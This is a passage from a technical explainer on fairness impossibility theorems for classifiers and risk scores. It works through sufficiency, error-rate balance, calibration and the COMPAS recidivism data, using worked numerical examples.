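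In the regulator example, the coin mixture does not quite meet this standard. It gives people in H with scores of 0.9 and 0.5 the same 95% chance of a positive label, and people with a score of 0.1 an 11% chance. Another rule reaches the same pair with chances of 100%, 83% and 17%, which rise with the score. Under this rule, no one with a score of 0.9 loses a positive label, but reversals affect more people, since 50 per 1,000 lose a positive label, compared with 32 under the coin mixture.

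Jain and colleagues give two further reasons for lotteries. Predictions are uncertain, so a strict ranking can repeatedly deny people whose claims it underestimates. And when many employers or lenders use the same score, a fixed cut-off can exclude the same person everywhere, whereas separate lotteries give that person some chance.

These arguments suit scarce goods such as jobs and kidneys better than burdens. Nobody has a claim to be detained, so Broome's theory gives no reason to detain a low-risk defendant by lottery instead of a high-risk one. The reply is also weaker when the good isn't scarce, as when a bank refuses an applicant a profitable loan in order to match another group's FOR.

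Randomising has a practical advantage under sufficiency and under other fairness constraints. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives an example in which the classifier must select equal shares of each group. The only deterministic classifiers that do so give everyone the same label and are wrong half the time, while a randomised one is wrong three-eighths of the time.

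A designer who wants neither lotteries nor reversals can leave some cases undecided. Canetti and colleagues show that using two cut-offs per group, and making no decision about people who score between them, can equalise PPV and FOR among everyone who gets a label.

### More than two groups

Each additional group adds another region that the shared pair must lie in, so the overlap shrinks or stays the same. Baumann and colleagues note that a smaller overlap forces groups further from their own best rules, which increases unfairness within them. Benger and Ligett expect exact sufficiency to fail more often in practice as the number of groups grows.

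Three groups can have no pair in common even when every two of them do. We can see this by adding a third group, M, with a base rate of 0.46, to H and L. In M, 10% of people have a score of 0.8, 80% have a score of 0.46 and 10% have a score of 0.12. M shares some pairs with H and others with L. To match both at once, it would need a PPV above 0.54 and a FOR below 0.38. But at a PPV of 0.54, M's lowest possible FOR is 0.40, and that minimum rises with the PPV. No pair therefore works for all three groups, even though M's top and bottom scores are well within the limits that determine whether two groups can share a pair.

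Benger and Ligett suggest looking instead for rules that minimise the differences in PPV and FOR between groups. Grazioso and colleagues defend equalising only the PPV, arguing that decision-makers mainly need to know that positive predictions are correct. They extend PPV parity to several groups and to predictions with more than two classes.

With soft thresholds, H, L and M can share any PPV above 0.54 and up to 0.80, but their FORs can then differ widely. At a PPV of 0.78, the FOR is 0.22 in H and L but 0.42 in M, where the score separates people so poorly that almost everyone gets a negative label.

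## Why can a shared PPV and FOR not come with equal error rates?

Where their boundaries cross, H and L share a PPV of 0.78 and a FOR of 0.22. With 1,000 people in each group, the counts are:

| | H | L |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True positives | 446 | 223 |
| False positives | 126 | 63 |
| False negatives | 94 | 157 |
| True negatives | 334 | 557 |
| True positive rate | 446/540 = 0.83 | 223/380 = 0.59 |
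| False positive rate | 126/460 = 0.27 | 63/620 = 0.10 |

H has twice as many positive labels as L. Because the PPV is the same, H also has twice as many true positives and twice as many false positives. Equal error rates would require H to have only 1.4 times as many true positives as L, because it has 1.4 times as many truly positive people. H would also need fewer false positives than L, because it has fewer truly negative people.

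### The proof

Suppose two groups with different base rates share a PPV of p and a FOR of q, with p above q, and that each group receives both labels. By the base-rate identity, a group's selection rate is μ = (π − q)/(p − q). True positives make up μp of the group and false positives make up μ(1 − p), so

TPR = μp/π = [p/(p − q)] × (1 − q/π),

FPR = μ(1 − p)/(1 − π) = [(1 − p)/(p − q)] × (π − q)/(1 − π).

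Benger and Ligett derive both rates in the same way. The factors in square brackets are the same in both groups, so any difference between the groups' rates comes from the base rate π.

A larger π makes q/π smaller, so the TPR rises with the base rate unless q = 0, where the TPR is always 1. A larger π also raises π − q and lowers 1 − π, so the FPR rises too unless p = 1, where the FPR is always 0. The groups can therefore match on both error rates only if p = 1 and q = 0, the corner (1, 0) of the plot, where the classifier makes no mistakes.

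The proof uses only the counts and doesn't assume calibrated scores or a threshold, so it applies to a judge's predictions as well as a computer's. Kleinberg and colleagues prove a related result for scores that take many values.

Starting from equal error rates leads to the same conflict, because a test with the same false positive and false negative rates in both groups has a higher PPV and a higher FOR in the group with the higher base rate.

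### Which group gets which errors

Under sufficiency, the group with the higher base rate always has the higher FPR and the lower FNR, apart from the ties at p = 1 and q = 0. Subtracting one group's rates from the other's gives the size of the gaps:

TPR gap = [pq/(p − q)] × (π_H − π_L)/(π_H π_L),

FPR gap = [(1 − p)(1 − q)/(p − q)] × (π_H − π_L)/((1 − π_H)(1 − π_L)).

The FNR gap is the TPR gap with the sign reversed. The TPR and FPR gaps both shrink if the PPV rises or the FOR falls, so a more informative score can reduce them. But with a given score, the PPV and FOR rise together along the arcs of the boundary, so reducing one gap tends to widen the other. The three lowest-cost shared pairs from the cost comparison illustrate this.

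| Shared pair | FPR in H and L | FPR gap | FNR in H and L | FNR gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.66, 0.10) | 0.58, 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.04, 0.13 | 0.09 |
| (0.78, 0.22) | 0.27, 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.17, 0.41 | 0.24 |
| (0.90, 0.30) | 0.09, 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.33, 0.68 | 0.35 |

Sufficiency can also widen the gaps in error rates between groups. With a single cut-off of 0.5, the gaps are 0.14 for FPR and 0.08 for FNR. If a miss counts twice as much as a false alarm, the way to achieve sufficiency with the lowest expected loss is to use a PPV of 0.66 and an FOR of 0.10, which more than doubles the FPR gap.

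Which group does worse depends on what a positive label leads to. If it leads to detention, people who would not reoffend are more likely to be detained if they are in H than if they are in L. If it leads to a loan, people who would repay are more likely to be refused if they are in L. In both cases, the group with the less favourable base rate does worse.

### Equal PPV is enough for the conflict

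Chouldechova reaches the conflict without assuming anything about the FOR. Among people labelled positive, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true positive. The number of true positives is the TPR, or 1 − FNR, times the number of truly positive people. Multiplying these and dividing by the number of truly negative people gives her identity:

FPR = [π/(1 − π)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

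For the Black defendants in ProPublica's counts, the three factors are 1.059, 0.588 and 0.720, and their product is the observed FPR of 0.448.

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, only the first factor differs. With base rates of 0.54 in H and 0.38 in L, the FPR in H must be 1.9 times the FPR in L. So when base rates differ, groups with equal PPV cannot also have equal error rates, apart from an exception described below.

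PPV parity alone does not determine which group has the higher FPR. Chouldechova writes that the group with the higher base rate will "generally" have a higher FPR and a lower FNR, but there are exceptions. Suppose a rule gives a positive label to everyone in L with a score of 0.9, but to only 30% of the people in H with that score. Both groups have a PPV of 0.90, but H now has the lower FPR (0.026 against 0.032) and the higher FNR (0.80 against 0.53). When PPVs are equal, a group with a higher base rate can have a lower FPR only if the rule identifies a smaller share of its positives than of the other group's.

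The 2016 version of Chouldechova's paper misstates when the identity applies. It says that if a score means the same thing in both groups, any cut-off gives both groups the same PPV. This is false in the running example, where a cut-off of 0.5 gives PPVs of 0.729 and 0.66. The 2017 version corrects the mistake and assumes PPV parity at the chosen cut-off.

### The exceptions

Summaries of the theorem often list two exceptions, equal base rates and perfect prediction, but PPV parity allows a third. If the PPV is 1 in both groups, the middle factor of the identity is zero, so the FPR is zero in both groups and the FNR can take any shared value below 1.

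For example, a tool might find half of the truly positive people in each group and never wrongly flag anyone. Both groups then have a PPV of 1, an FPR of 0 and an FNR of 0.5. But the FOR is 0.37 in H and 0.23 in L, so sufficiency fails. The 2016 version of the paper excludes this case by requiring a PPV strictly between 0 and 1. The 2017 version omits this condition.

A matching identity links the FOR to the error rates:

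FNR = [(1 − π)/π] × [FOR/(1 − FOR)] × (1 − FPR).

If the FOR is 0 in both groups, neither group has any misses. The FPRs can be equal too, but then the PPVs differ. The two identities and the formulas for a shared pair together cover every set of three rates.

| Rates that are equal across groups | Condition if base rates differ |
| --- | --- |
| PPV, FPR and FNR | PPV is 1 |
| FOR, FPR and FNR | FOR is 0 |
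| PPV, FOR and FPR | PPV is 1 |
| PPV, FOR and FNR | FOR is 0 |
| All four | PPV is 1 and FOR is 0 |

The table covers only cases where the PPV is above the FOR. Each exception requires a classifier that makes either no false positives or no false negatives. No such classifier exists for H and L, because their scores run from 0.1 to 0.9.

### What the COMPAS data show

In the Broward County data, Chouldechova found that the two racial groups had roughly equal PPVs at COMPAS cut-offs of 5 and above, but their FPRs and FNRs differed across the range of cut-offs. Some critics of ProPublica wanted to count only scores above 7 as high risk, but Chouldechova argues that this fits poorly with estimates that a miss is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm.

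Differences in criminal history explain only part of the FPR gap. The gap persisted among defendants with few prior offences and among those charged only with misdemeanours. Among people with no new arrest, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

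Chouldechova then calculated that equalising the FPRs, while holding the PPV for Black defendants at the white value of 0.59, would require their FNR to rise from 0.28 to about 0.7. In ProPublica's counts, the tool would miss about 1,290 of the 1,901 Black defendants with a new arrest, instead of 532. The FOR for Black defendants would rise to about 48%, compared with 29% for white defendants. Equalising the FNRs instead, at the white value of 0.48, would leave the FPR for Black defendants at 0.38, well above the white rate of 0.23. She suggests that giving up PPV parity may be preferable, at least in some cases.

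Unequal error rates can lead directly to unequal punishment. If a high-risk label added one year to a sentence, Black defendants with no new arrest would serve on average 11 weeks more than white defendants with no new arrest. Among defendants with a new arrest, the difference would be 10 weeks. Chouldechova also applied two hypothetical sentencing rules to the Broward County defendants, using sentence ranges from Pennsylvania. Under both rules, Black defendants received longer average sentences than white defendants, whether or not they had a new arrest, except on the most serious charges, where the samples were small.

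According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a processing error in ProPublica's data inflated the overall two-year recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the predictive values but has little effect on FPR and FNR. If the correction lowered the odds of a new arrest by the same factor in both groups, the PPVs at ProPublica's cut-off would fall from 63% and 59% to about 54% and 50%. The disparity in error rates that ProPublica reported would remain.

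### Error rates at the best shared COMPAS pair

The most accurate COMPAS rule that Benger and Ligett found under sufficiency has a PPV of 0.6446 and a FOR of 0.3346. Putting these values and base rates of 51% and 39% into the formulas gives estimates of the rule's error rates. The same method works for their most accurate single cut-off, which does not satisfy sufficiency.

| Rule | FPR, Black and white | FNR, Black and white |
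| --- | --- | --- |
| ProPublica's cut-off (measured) | 0.45, 0.23 | 0.28, 0.48 |
| Most accurate single cut-off (estimated) | 0.30, 0.10 | 0.38, 0.68 |
| Most accurate rule under sufficiency (estimated) | 0.41, 0.10 | 0.28, 0.70 |

Compared with the single cut-off, sufficiency widens the FPR gap from 0.20 to 0.31 and the FNR gap from 0.30 to 0.42. Most of the change comes from the lower cut-off for Black defendants, which flags more of those who would not be rearrested. Equalising the measure that Northpointe defended would therefore widen the error-rate gaps that ProPublica criticised.

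The estimates for white defendants are rough because their base rate is close to the shared FOR, so a small change in the base rate changes the estimates a lot. The pooled scores that Benger and Ligett used imply a white base rate closer to 41%. At that rate, the white FPR under sufficiency would be about 0.15, and sufficiency would still widen the FPR gap from 0.16 to 0.26.

### Which criteria can hold together

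Any two of the four rates (PPV, FOR, FPR and FNR) can be equal across groups with different base rates, but no three can, apart from the exceptions above. *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions* (Defrance and De Bie, 2025) extends this analysis to seven criteria: equality across groups in each of the four rates, in selection rate, in accuracy, and in the ratio of false negatives to false positives.

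They count a combination of criteria as possible if the four counts in each group can still vary over a real range, for a real range of unequal base rates. This excludes the exceptions above, because they fix one of the counts at zero. All 21 pairs of criteria are possible, but only five of the 35 sets of three are, and no set of four is.

| Equal across groups | What this requires |
| --- | --- |
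| Selection rate, FPR and FNR | The labels carry no information about the outcome |
| FPR, FNR and accuracy | FPR equals FNR |
| PPV, FNR and the ratio of errors | Nothing extra: any two imply the other |
| FOR, FPR and the ratio of errors | Nothing extra: any two imply the other |
| PPV, FOR and accuracy | PPV and FOR add up to 1 |

Defrance and De Bie acknowledge that the combination in the top row is useless in practice. They solve the one in the bottom row numerically, but the condition can also be derived with a short argument. Accuracy is an average of the PPV and 1 − FOR, weighted by how many people receive each label. Under sufficiency, groups with different base rates have different selection rates, so the weights differ between groups. Their accuracies can therefore be equal only if the PPV equals 1 − FOR.

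H and L meet this condition at (0.78, 0.22), where accuracy is 0.78 in both groups. The shared COMPAS pair nearly meets it, since its PPV and FOR add up to 0.98, and the estimated accuracies are 0.65 for Black defendants and 0.66 for white defendants. An auditor who checked only PPV, FOR and accuracy would find almost no difference between the groups, even though the estimated FPRs are 0.41 and 0.10.

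Seven pairs of criteria cannot be combined with any further criterion. Four of them combine equal selection rates with equal PPV, equal FOR, equal accuracy or an equal ratio of errors. The other three are equal accuracy with an equal ratio of errors, equal PPV with equal FPR, and equal FOR with equal FNR.

Defrance and De Bie find that requiring equal PPV and equal FPR for COMPAS produces a large difference in accuracy between the groups. They consider this pair because both measures concern people wrongly labelled high risk. By Chouldechova's identity, with base rates of 51% and 39%, the TPR for Black defendants can be only about 61% of the TPR for white defendants. Even if the tool identified every white defendant who would be arrested again, it would have to miss 39% of the Black defendants who would be.

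The available score may be unable to produce a combination of rates even when the counts are consistent. For example, two groups with base rates of 0.54 and 0.38 can mathematically have equal FNRs and a shared PPV of 0.95, but no rule based on the scores of H and L has a PPV above 0.90.

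## Does the conflict also hold for risk scores?

A risk score such as a COMPAS grade has no false positive rate until someone picks a cut-off, so the proof for yes/no labels doesn't cover it. Kleinberg and colleagues compare average scores instead of error rates and prove that the same conflict holds for calibrated scores.

### Bins and three conditions

In their model, a feature vector contains all the information a tool has about a person, such as a defendant's age, charge and number of earlier arrests. The tool can't distinguish between people with the same feature vector, but it is given the exact share of them who are truly positive. A limit that holds even with exact shares also applies to real tools, which have to estimate them.

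The tool sorts people into bins by their feature vectors, and it may randomly split people with the same feature vector among several bins. Everyone in a bin gets the same score, which is their estimated probability of being positive. Groups H and L have three bins, with scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1.

Kleinberg and colleagues set three conditions:

- *Calibration within groups*: in every bin, the expected share of positives among each group's members equals the bin's score.
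- *Balance for the negative class*: truly negative people have the same average score in both groups.
- *Balance for the positive class*: truly positive people have the same average score in both groups.

If the second condition fails, truly negative people in one group have higher scores on average than those in the other, although they have done nothing to warrant the higher scores. In the COMPAS dispute, ProPublica complained that the tool violated the two balance conditions, and the tool's defenders replied that it was calibrated.

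*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) uses two *generalised error rates*. A group's generalised false positive rate is x, the average score of its members who are truly negative. Its generalised false negative rate is 1 − y, where y is the average score of its members who are truly positive.

### Two lines that meet at one point

The proof starts from the earlier fact that if a score is calibrated within groups, each group's average score equals its base rate π. The total score in a group therefore equals its number of positives, which is 540 for a group of 1,000 people with H's base rate.

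True negatives make up 1 − π of the group and true positives make up π, so the average score is also (1 − π)x + πy. Therefore

(1 − π)x + πy = π.

On a plot of y against x, this is a straight line for each group, which we can rewrite as

y = 1 − [(1 − π)/π] × x.

Every such line passes through the point (0, 1), and its slope depends only on the base rate. The balance conditions require both groups to have the same x and the same y, so their shared point must lie on both lines. If the base rates differ, the slopes differ, and the lines meet only at (0, 1). Since all scores are between 0 and 1, the tool must predict perfectly at this point, with a score of 0 for everyone who is actually negative and 1 for everyone who is actually positive.

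The scores of H and L are not perfect, so the two groups have different averages.

| Per 1,000 people | H | L |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total score of true negatives | 138 | 138 |
| Number of true negatives | 460 | 620 |
| Average score of true negatives (x) | 0.300 | 0.223 |
| Total score of true positives | 402 | 242 |
| Number of true positives | 540 | 380 |
| Average score of true positives (y) | 0.744 | 0.637 |

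Each point lies on its group's line. For H, 0.46 × 0.300 + 0.54 × 0.744 = 0.54, and for L, 0.62 × 0.223 + 0.38 × 0.637 = 0.38.

The table also shows where the conflict comes from. The total score equals the number of positives, so any points given to negatives are missing from positives. In both groups, negatives received 138 points. This excess is spread over 460 negatives in H and 620 in L, so the average score of negatives is higher in H. The matching shortfall is spread over 540 positives in H but only 380 in L, so the average score of positives is lower in L. The two groups could match on both averages only if negatives received no points.

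The theorem has two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal base rates. If the base rates are equal, the two lines coincide, but the groups can still be at different points on that line. In the earlier example, both groups had a base rate of 0.5, but one group's scores were spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9 and the other's were concentrated around 0.5. Their (x, y) values are (0.37, 0.63) and (0.42, 0.58), so neither balance condition holds. A designer could satisfy all three conditions by giving everyone a score of 0.5, but the score would then be useless for telling people apart.

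In *On the Possibility of Testimonial Justice*, Stewart and Nielsen (2020) apply the theorem to people who judge whether a witness is credible. Suppose 60% of white witnesses and 40% of Black witnesses are credible, and a jury's estimates are calibrated for both groups but imperfect. Then the jury must trust credible Black witnesses less on average than credible white ones, or trust non-credible white witnesses more than non-credible Black ones, or both. Stewart and Nielsen also note that Borsboom and colleagues proved a similar result in psychometrics in 2008, eight years before the COMPAS dispute.

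### What the theorem implies for labels

A classifier with the same PPV and FOR in both groups is a calibrated score with two bins. Give everyone labelled positive the score p and everyone labelled negative the score q. The average scores are then

x = q + (p − q) × FPR,

y = q + (p − q) × TPR.

If p is above q, the groups have equal averages exactly when they have equal error rates. The theorem for scores therefore includes the conflict between sufficiency and error-rate balance as a special case. At the shared pair (0.78, 0.22), the point (x, y) is (0.373, 0.682) for H and (0.277, 0.548) for L. Both points are on the same lines as before but further from (0, 1), because the labels carry less information than the scores.

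The yes/no proof doesn't imply the theorem for scores with three or more values, which need the separate argument about averages. Even if such a score is calibrated, thresholding it usually produces labels with different PPVs or FORs in the two groups. The yes/no proof requires both groups to have the same PPV and FOR, so it doesn't apply to those labels.

Kleinberg and colleagues published that argument in 2016, a decade before Benger and Ligett characterised the feasible region for scores with finitely many values. Neither result implies the other. The feasible region is the set of PPV and FOR pairs that a particular score can reach, which the theorem doesn't address. The theorem applies to every calibrated score, even one that nobody uses to assign labels.

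The theorem also allows a calibrated score to produce labels with equal error rates. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation*, a 2022 article, gives an example with two groups of 50 people:

| | First group | Second group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True positives and negatives | 40 and 10 | 10 and 40 |
| People with a score above 0 | all 40 positives, 2 negatives | all 10 positives, 8 negatives |
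| Their score | 40/42 = 0.95 | 10/18 = 0.56 |
| Average score of negatives (x) | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Average score of positives (y) | 0.95 | 0.56 |

Suppose a rule labels everyone whose score is above 0 as positive. Its true positive rate is 1 and its false positive rate is 0.2 in both groups, but its PPV is 0.95 in one group and 0.56 in the other. The scores are calibrated, but neither balance condition holds.

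This is possible because an average score combines the error rates at many cut-offs. In H and L, for example,

x = 0.1 + 0.4 × (FPR at a cut-off of 0.5) + 0.4 × (FPR at a cut-off of 0.9).

The same formula gives y from the true positive rates. If both error rates were equal across groups at every cut-off, the averages would be equal too, which the theorem rules out. The error rates can still be equal at one chosen cut-off. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) build on this in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* by requiring the score to be calibrated and the labels to have equal error rates.

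Researchers use "equalised odds" to mean several of these conditions. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) distinguish equal average scores, equal error rates at one cut-off, and equal distributions of scores among people with the same outcome. Equal distributions imply the other two, but neither of those implies the other.

### Group membership and lotteries

Giving the tool each person's group does not avoid the conflict. In the model, the tool scores people using only their feature vectors, but a feature vector can include the person's group. Kleinberg and colleagues show how to convert any case into one where it does, by replacing each feature vector with two versions, one for each group. The theorem still applies however differently the tool then treats the groups, because the proof uses only each group's base rate and average scores.

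Lotteries fail for a similar reason. A lottery among people with the same feature vector doesn't depend on who is truly positive, so it sends positives and negatives to each bin in the same proportions. If every bin is still calibrated, the group's expected total score still equals its number of positives. A lottery can therefore move a group's point only along its line, though this may match one of the other group's averages.

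### Weaker forms of calibration

The proof assumes only that each group's average score equals its base rate, which is weaker than calibration in every bin. The conflict therefore also holds for scores that are miscalibrated in every bin, as long as the errors cancel out within each group.

*An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) weakens the requirement further. Eva had proposed Base Rate Tracking, which allows a group's average score to differ from its base rate as long as the difference has the same size and direction in every group. The criterion is meant to ensure that a tool treats one group as riskier than another only to the extent that it is.

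In their example, two out of three Asian people and one out of three Hispanic people have the predicted property. A tool gives every Asian person a score of 5/6 and every Hispanic person a score of 1/2. Both scores are 1/6 above the group's base rate, so the tool satisfies Base Rate Tracking but is not calibrated. It still violates both balance conditions, because the average score is 5/6 for Asian people and 1/2 for Hispanic people, both among those who have the property and among those who don't.

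Stewart and colleagues prove that when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, a tool that satisfies Base Rate Tracking must violate at least one of the balance conditions. If two groups share the same x and y, each group's average score is x + π(y − x). For base rates of 0.54 and 0.38, the averages differ by 0.16 × (y − x). Base Rate Tracking requires a difference of 0.16, so y − x must be 1, which again leaves only the point (0, 1).

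They also consider a version in which the average score divided by the base rate must be the same in every group. They state that it leads to the same conclusion, but they overlook an exception. With a shared x and y, the ratio is (y − x) + x/π, which is the same for different base rates if x = 0, whatever the value of y. For example, a tool might give a score of 1 to half of the truly positive people in each group and 0 to everyone else. The average score is then half the base rate in both groups, and both balance conditions hold, but the tool misses half of the positives. This exception resembles the one for labels with a PPV of 1, and it is just as unrealistic, because every truly negative person must have a score of 0.

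Another way to weaken calibration is to require only sufficiency, which means that each score value has the same rate of positives in both groups, whatever that value is. The values are then arbitrary, so it makes more sense to compare whole score distributions than averages. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that if base rates differ, a score that satisfies sufficiency can have the same distribution in both groups within each outcome class only if it separates positives from negatives perfectly. Nielsen and Stewart give a five-person example in which every positive scores 4/5 and every negative scores 3/4. These scores are badly calibrated, but anyone who knew what they meant could predict every outcome.

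Nielsen and Stewart do find a condition weak enough to avoid the conflict. This condition, which they call Spanning, requires only that a group's base rate lie between the group's lowest and highest scores. In their simplest example, the two groups have base rates of 1/3 and 2/3, and in both groups every negative scores 1/3 and every positive scores 2/3. Spanning and both balance conditions hold, but the scores also separate positives from negatives perfectly.

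More realistic examples exist, but they show that Spanning is a weak condition. If a tool's only scores are 0 and 1, Spanning holds whenever both scores occur in each group. Any classifier that has equal error rates and uses both labels in each group therefore satisfies Spanning, however much its PPVs differ between groups. Nielsen and Stewart accept this and propose Spanning as one necessary condition of fairness among others.

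### Outcomes with more than two values

The theorem assumes that each person is either positive or negative. In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) derive the theorem as a special case of a more general equation and show that the conflict can disappear when the outcome is a quantity.

Suppose a model predicts how many days patients will spend in hospital. It predicts 1 day for everyone who will stay 0 or 2 days, and 11 days for everyone who will stay 10 or 12. In both groups, half of the patients with each prediction have the shorter of the two stays. The predictions are calibrated because patients predicted to stay 11 days do so on average in both groups, and likewise for 1 day. They are also balanced because patients with the same actual stay get the same prediction in both groups. If 70% of one group and 40% of the other have the longer prediction,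 the average stays are 8 days and 5 days. The model satisfies every condition even though these averages differ and every prediction is off by a day.

The model can do this because it always identifies the right range and errs only within it. A yes/no outcome has only two values, so a score that always identified the right one would be perfect. Elzayn and Goldin also give a condition under which the conflict extends to quantities, so predicting a quantity doesn't always avoid the conflict.

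### Can a longer list of criteria certify fairness?

The results so far show that certain criteria can't hold together. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that even when criteria are compatible, passing a finite list of them isn't enough to show that a tool is fair, in the sense that two groups can pass every criterion on the list and still differ in a way that another criterion would detect.

In the basic version of their theorem, a criterion takes some function of a person's data and requires its average to be the same in both groups. For instance, if the function is 1 for scores above 0.7 and 0 otherwise, the criterion requires the same share of each group to score above 0.7. The group with evenly spread scores and the group with concentrated scores both have an average score of 0.5, so they meet a criterion of equal average scores. But they fail the 0.7 criterion, because 22% of the first group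 and 12.5% of the second score above 0.7.

The proof represents the difference between the two groups' data as a vector and each criterion as a direction. A criterion holds if its direction is perpendicular to the difference vector. If the groups differ, this vector isn't zero, so a criterion that points along it fails, even if every criterion on an auditor's list holds. The auditor can add the failed criterion to the list, but the same argument applies to the longer list.

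The theorem has weaker implications for fairness than Matsui Smola and Smola suggest, because it counts any difference between the groups' data as unfairness. If two groups have different base rates and the data help to predict the outcome, their data will usually differ too, and many of the differences are harmless. Matsui Smola and Smola acknowledge that whether a difference matters for a decision depends on the application. Also, when the data take finitely many values, a finite list of criteria can be enough to establish that the groups have the same distribution. For the three scores in H and L, it would be enough that the groups had equal shares with a score of 0.9 and equal shares with a score of 0.5.

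Short lists of criteria can also detect most of the difference in practice. The researchers chose criteria that follow the main directions in which people's data vary. On the COMPAS data, two of these criteria accounted for about 90% of the squared difference between Black and white defendants. Reaching the same share took 12 criteria on one census dataset and 30 on another.

An infinite list of conditions can cover every possible difference in a score's distribution. The earlier conflicts still apply to such lists, because each list establishes one of three properties, and no two of these properties can hold together when base rates differ.

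| Properties required of the score | What is possible if base rates differ |
| --- | --- |
| Same distribution overall, and same distribution within each outcome class | Only a score that carries no information about the outcome |
| Same distribution within each outcome class, and sufficiency | Only a score that separates the outcomes perfectly |
| Same distribution overall, and sufficiency | No score |

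The last row holds because, if each score value had the same rate of positives in both groups and equal shares of both groups had each value, the base rates would be equal.

Matsui Smola and Smola also connect finite lists to the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues. Suppose that, within each outcome class, a calibrated score satisfies the best m criteria for having the same distribution in both groups. Then the average distance between a person's score and their true outcome, 0 or 1, is at most

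1/(√(m + 1) × |π_H − π_L|).

As m grows, the bound approaches zero and the score has to approach perfect prediction, but the bound is loose. With a base-rate gap of 0.16, the list needs 39 criteria for each of the two outcome classes before the bound is no longer above 1 and can rule anything out. Forcing the average distance below 0.1 would take about 3,900 criteria for each class.

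## Can a calibrated score match just one error rate?

When base rates differ, an imperfect calibrated score can't equalise both generalised error rates. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss and colleagues keep the score calibrated in both groups but require the groups to match only on the generalised false negative rate (FNR), the generalised false positive rate (FPR), or a weighted sum of the two. This is often possible, but their method discards information about the group with the lower error. They prove that no other calibrated score makes the groups match with smaller errors.

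### The line of calibrated classifiers

As the proof for risk scores showed, the points that a calibrated score gives to truly negative people equal the points missing from truly positive people. People with a score of s add s(1 − s) each, on average, to both totals. If V is the average of s(1 − s) across the group, then

V = (1 − π) × generalised FPR = π × generalised FNR.

Dividing by π gives the relation that Pleiss and colleagues take from Kleinberg and colleagues:

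generalised FNR = [(1 − π)/π] × generalised FPR.

This is the line from that proof, with the generalised FNR on the vertical axis instead of the average score of positives, so the perfect score is now at (0, 0). The score that gives everyone the base rate is at the other end, with a generalised FPR of π and a generalised FNR of 1 − π. The slope is 0.85 for H and 1.63 for L.

No calibrated score lies beyond that end. V equals π(1 − π) minus the variance of the scores, so it is largest when everyone has the same score.

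| | H | L |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| Generalised FPR | 0.300 | 0.223 |
| Generalised FNR | 0.256 | 0.363 |
| Generalised FPR if everyone gets the base rate | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Generalised FNR if everyone gets the base rate | 0.46 | 0.62 |

Moving a cut-off lowers one error rate and raises the other. Along the line of calibrated scores, the two generalised error rates rise and fall together, so a calibrated score that has a lower rate for one type of error also has a lower rate for the other.

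### Matching a single cost

Pleiss and colleagues define the cost of a score in a group as

g = a × generalised FPR + b × generalised FNR,

where a and b are not negative, are not both zero, and may differ between groups. Setting a = 0 and b = 1 in both groups means matching the generalised FNR. A recruiter who worries about underestimating qualified people might choose this. Setting a = 1 and b = 0 means matching the generalised FPR, which suits a court that worries about high scores for people who won't reoffend.

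Whatever the weights, the cost rises steadily along a group's line, from zero at the perfect score to a maximum at the base-rate score, so each cost in that range corresponds to exactly one point on the line.

The main assumption is that the designer already has the best calibrated score available for each group. The designer therefore can't lower the error rate in the group where it is higher, and can only match the two rates by raising the lower one. This is possible if and only if the higher rate is no more than the maximum a calibrated score can have in the other group.

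Of the two groups, L has the higher generalised FNR, at 0.363. H's generalised FNR can be raised to at most 0.46, by giving everyone in H the group's base rate, so a match is feasible. If L's score were weaker and its generalised FNR were 0.50, H could not match it.

### Withholding scores at random

To raise the cost in the better-served group, the method gives each member of that group the base rate instead of their own score with probability α. The group's cost is then a mixture of its old cost and its maximum, in the proportions 1 − α and α. The right probability is therefore

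α = (target cost − old cost)/(maximum cost − old cost).

Matching the generalised FNR of H to that of L needs α = (0.363 − 0.256)/(0.46 − 0.256), or about 0.53. More than half of H loses its scores. Out of 1,900 people in H, the method withholds the scores of 1,000:

| Score after withholding | People in H | Truly positive | Share positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 360 | 324 | 0.90 |
| 0.54 | 1,000 | 540 | 0.54 |
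| 0.5 | 270 | 135 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 270 | 27 | 0.10 |

The new scores are still calibrated. The 1,000 people are a random sample of H, so 54% of them are positive, which matches their new score of 0.54. Those who keep a score of 0.9 are a random sample of everyone who had it, so 90% of them are positive. The coin mixing that moves a yes/no rule towards (π, π) in the plot of PPV and FOR works for the same reason.

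Both groups now have a generalised FNR of 0.363. But as H's FNR rises, its generalised FPR also rises, from 0.300 to 0.426, while L's stays at 0.223. The gap in generalised FPR grows from 0.08 to 0.20.

If the designer matches the generalised FPR instead, L is the better-served group, so the method withholds 49% of L's scores. The gap in generalised FNR then grows from 0.11 to 0.23.

Pleiss and colleagues write that matching one error rate necessarily widens the gap in the other. This is true of H and L because each does better on one of the two rates, but it isn't true when one group does worse on both. Suppose H instead had a generalised FPR of 0.43 and FNR of 0.37, and L had 0.16 and 0.26. Withholding scores in L until the FNRs match would narrow the FPR gap from 0.27 to 0.21.

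### Why no calibrated pair does better

By assumption, no calibrated score for L has a generalised FNR below 0.363. Any matching score for H must therefore have a generalised FNR of at least 0.363 and, from H's line, a generalised FPR of at least 0.426. The method reaches all these minimums at once, so no other calibrated match gives either group a lower rate of either kind.

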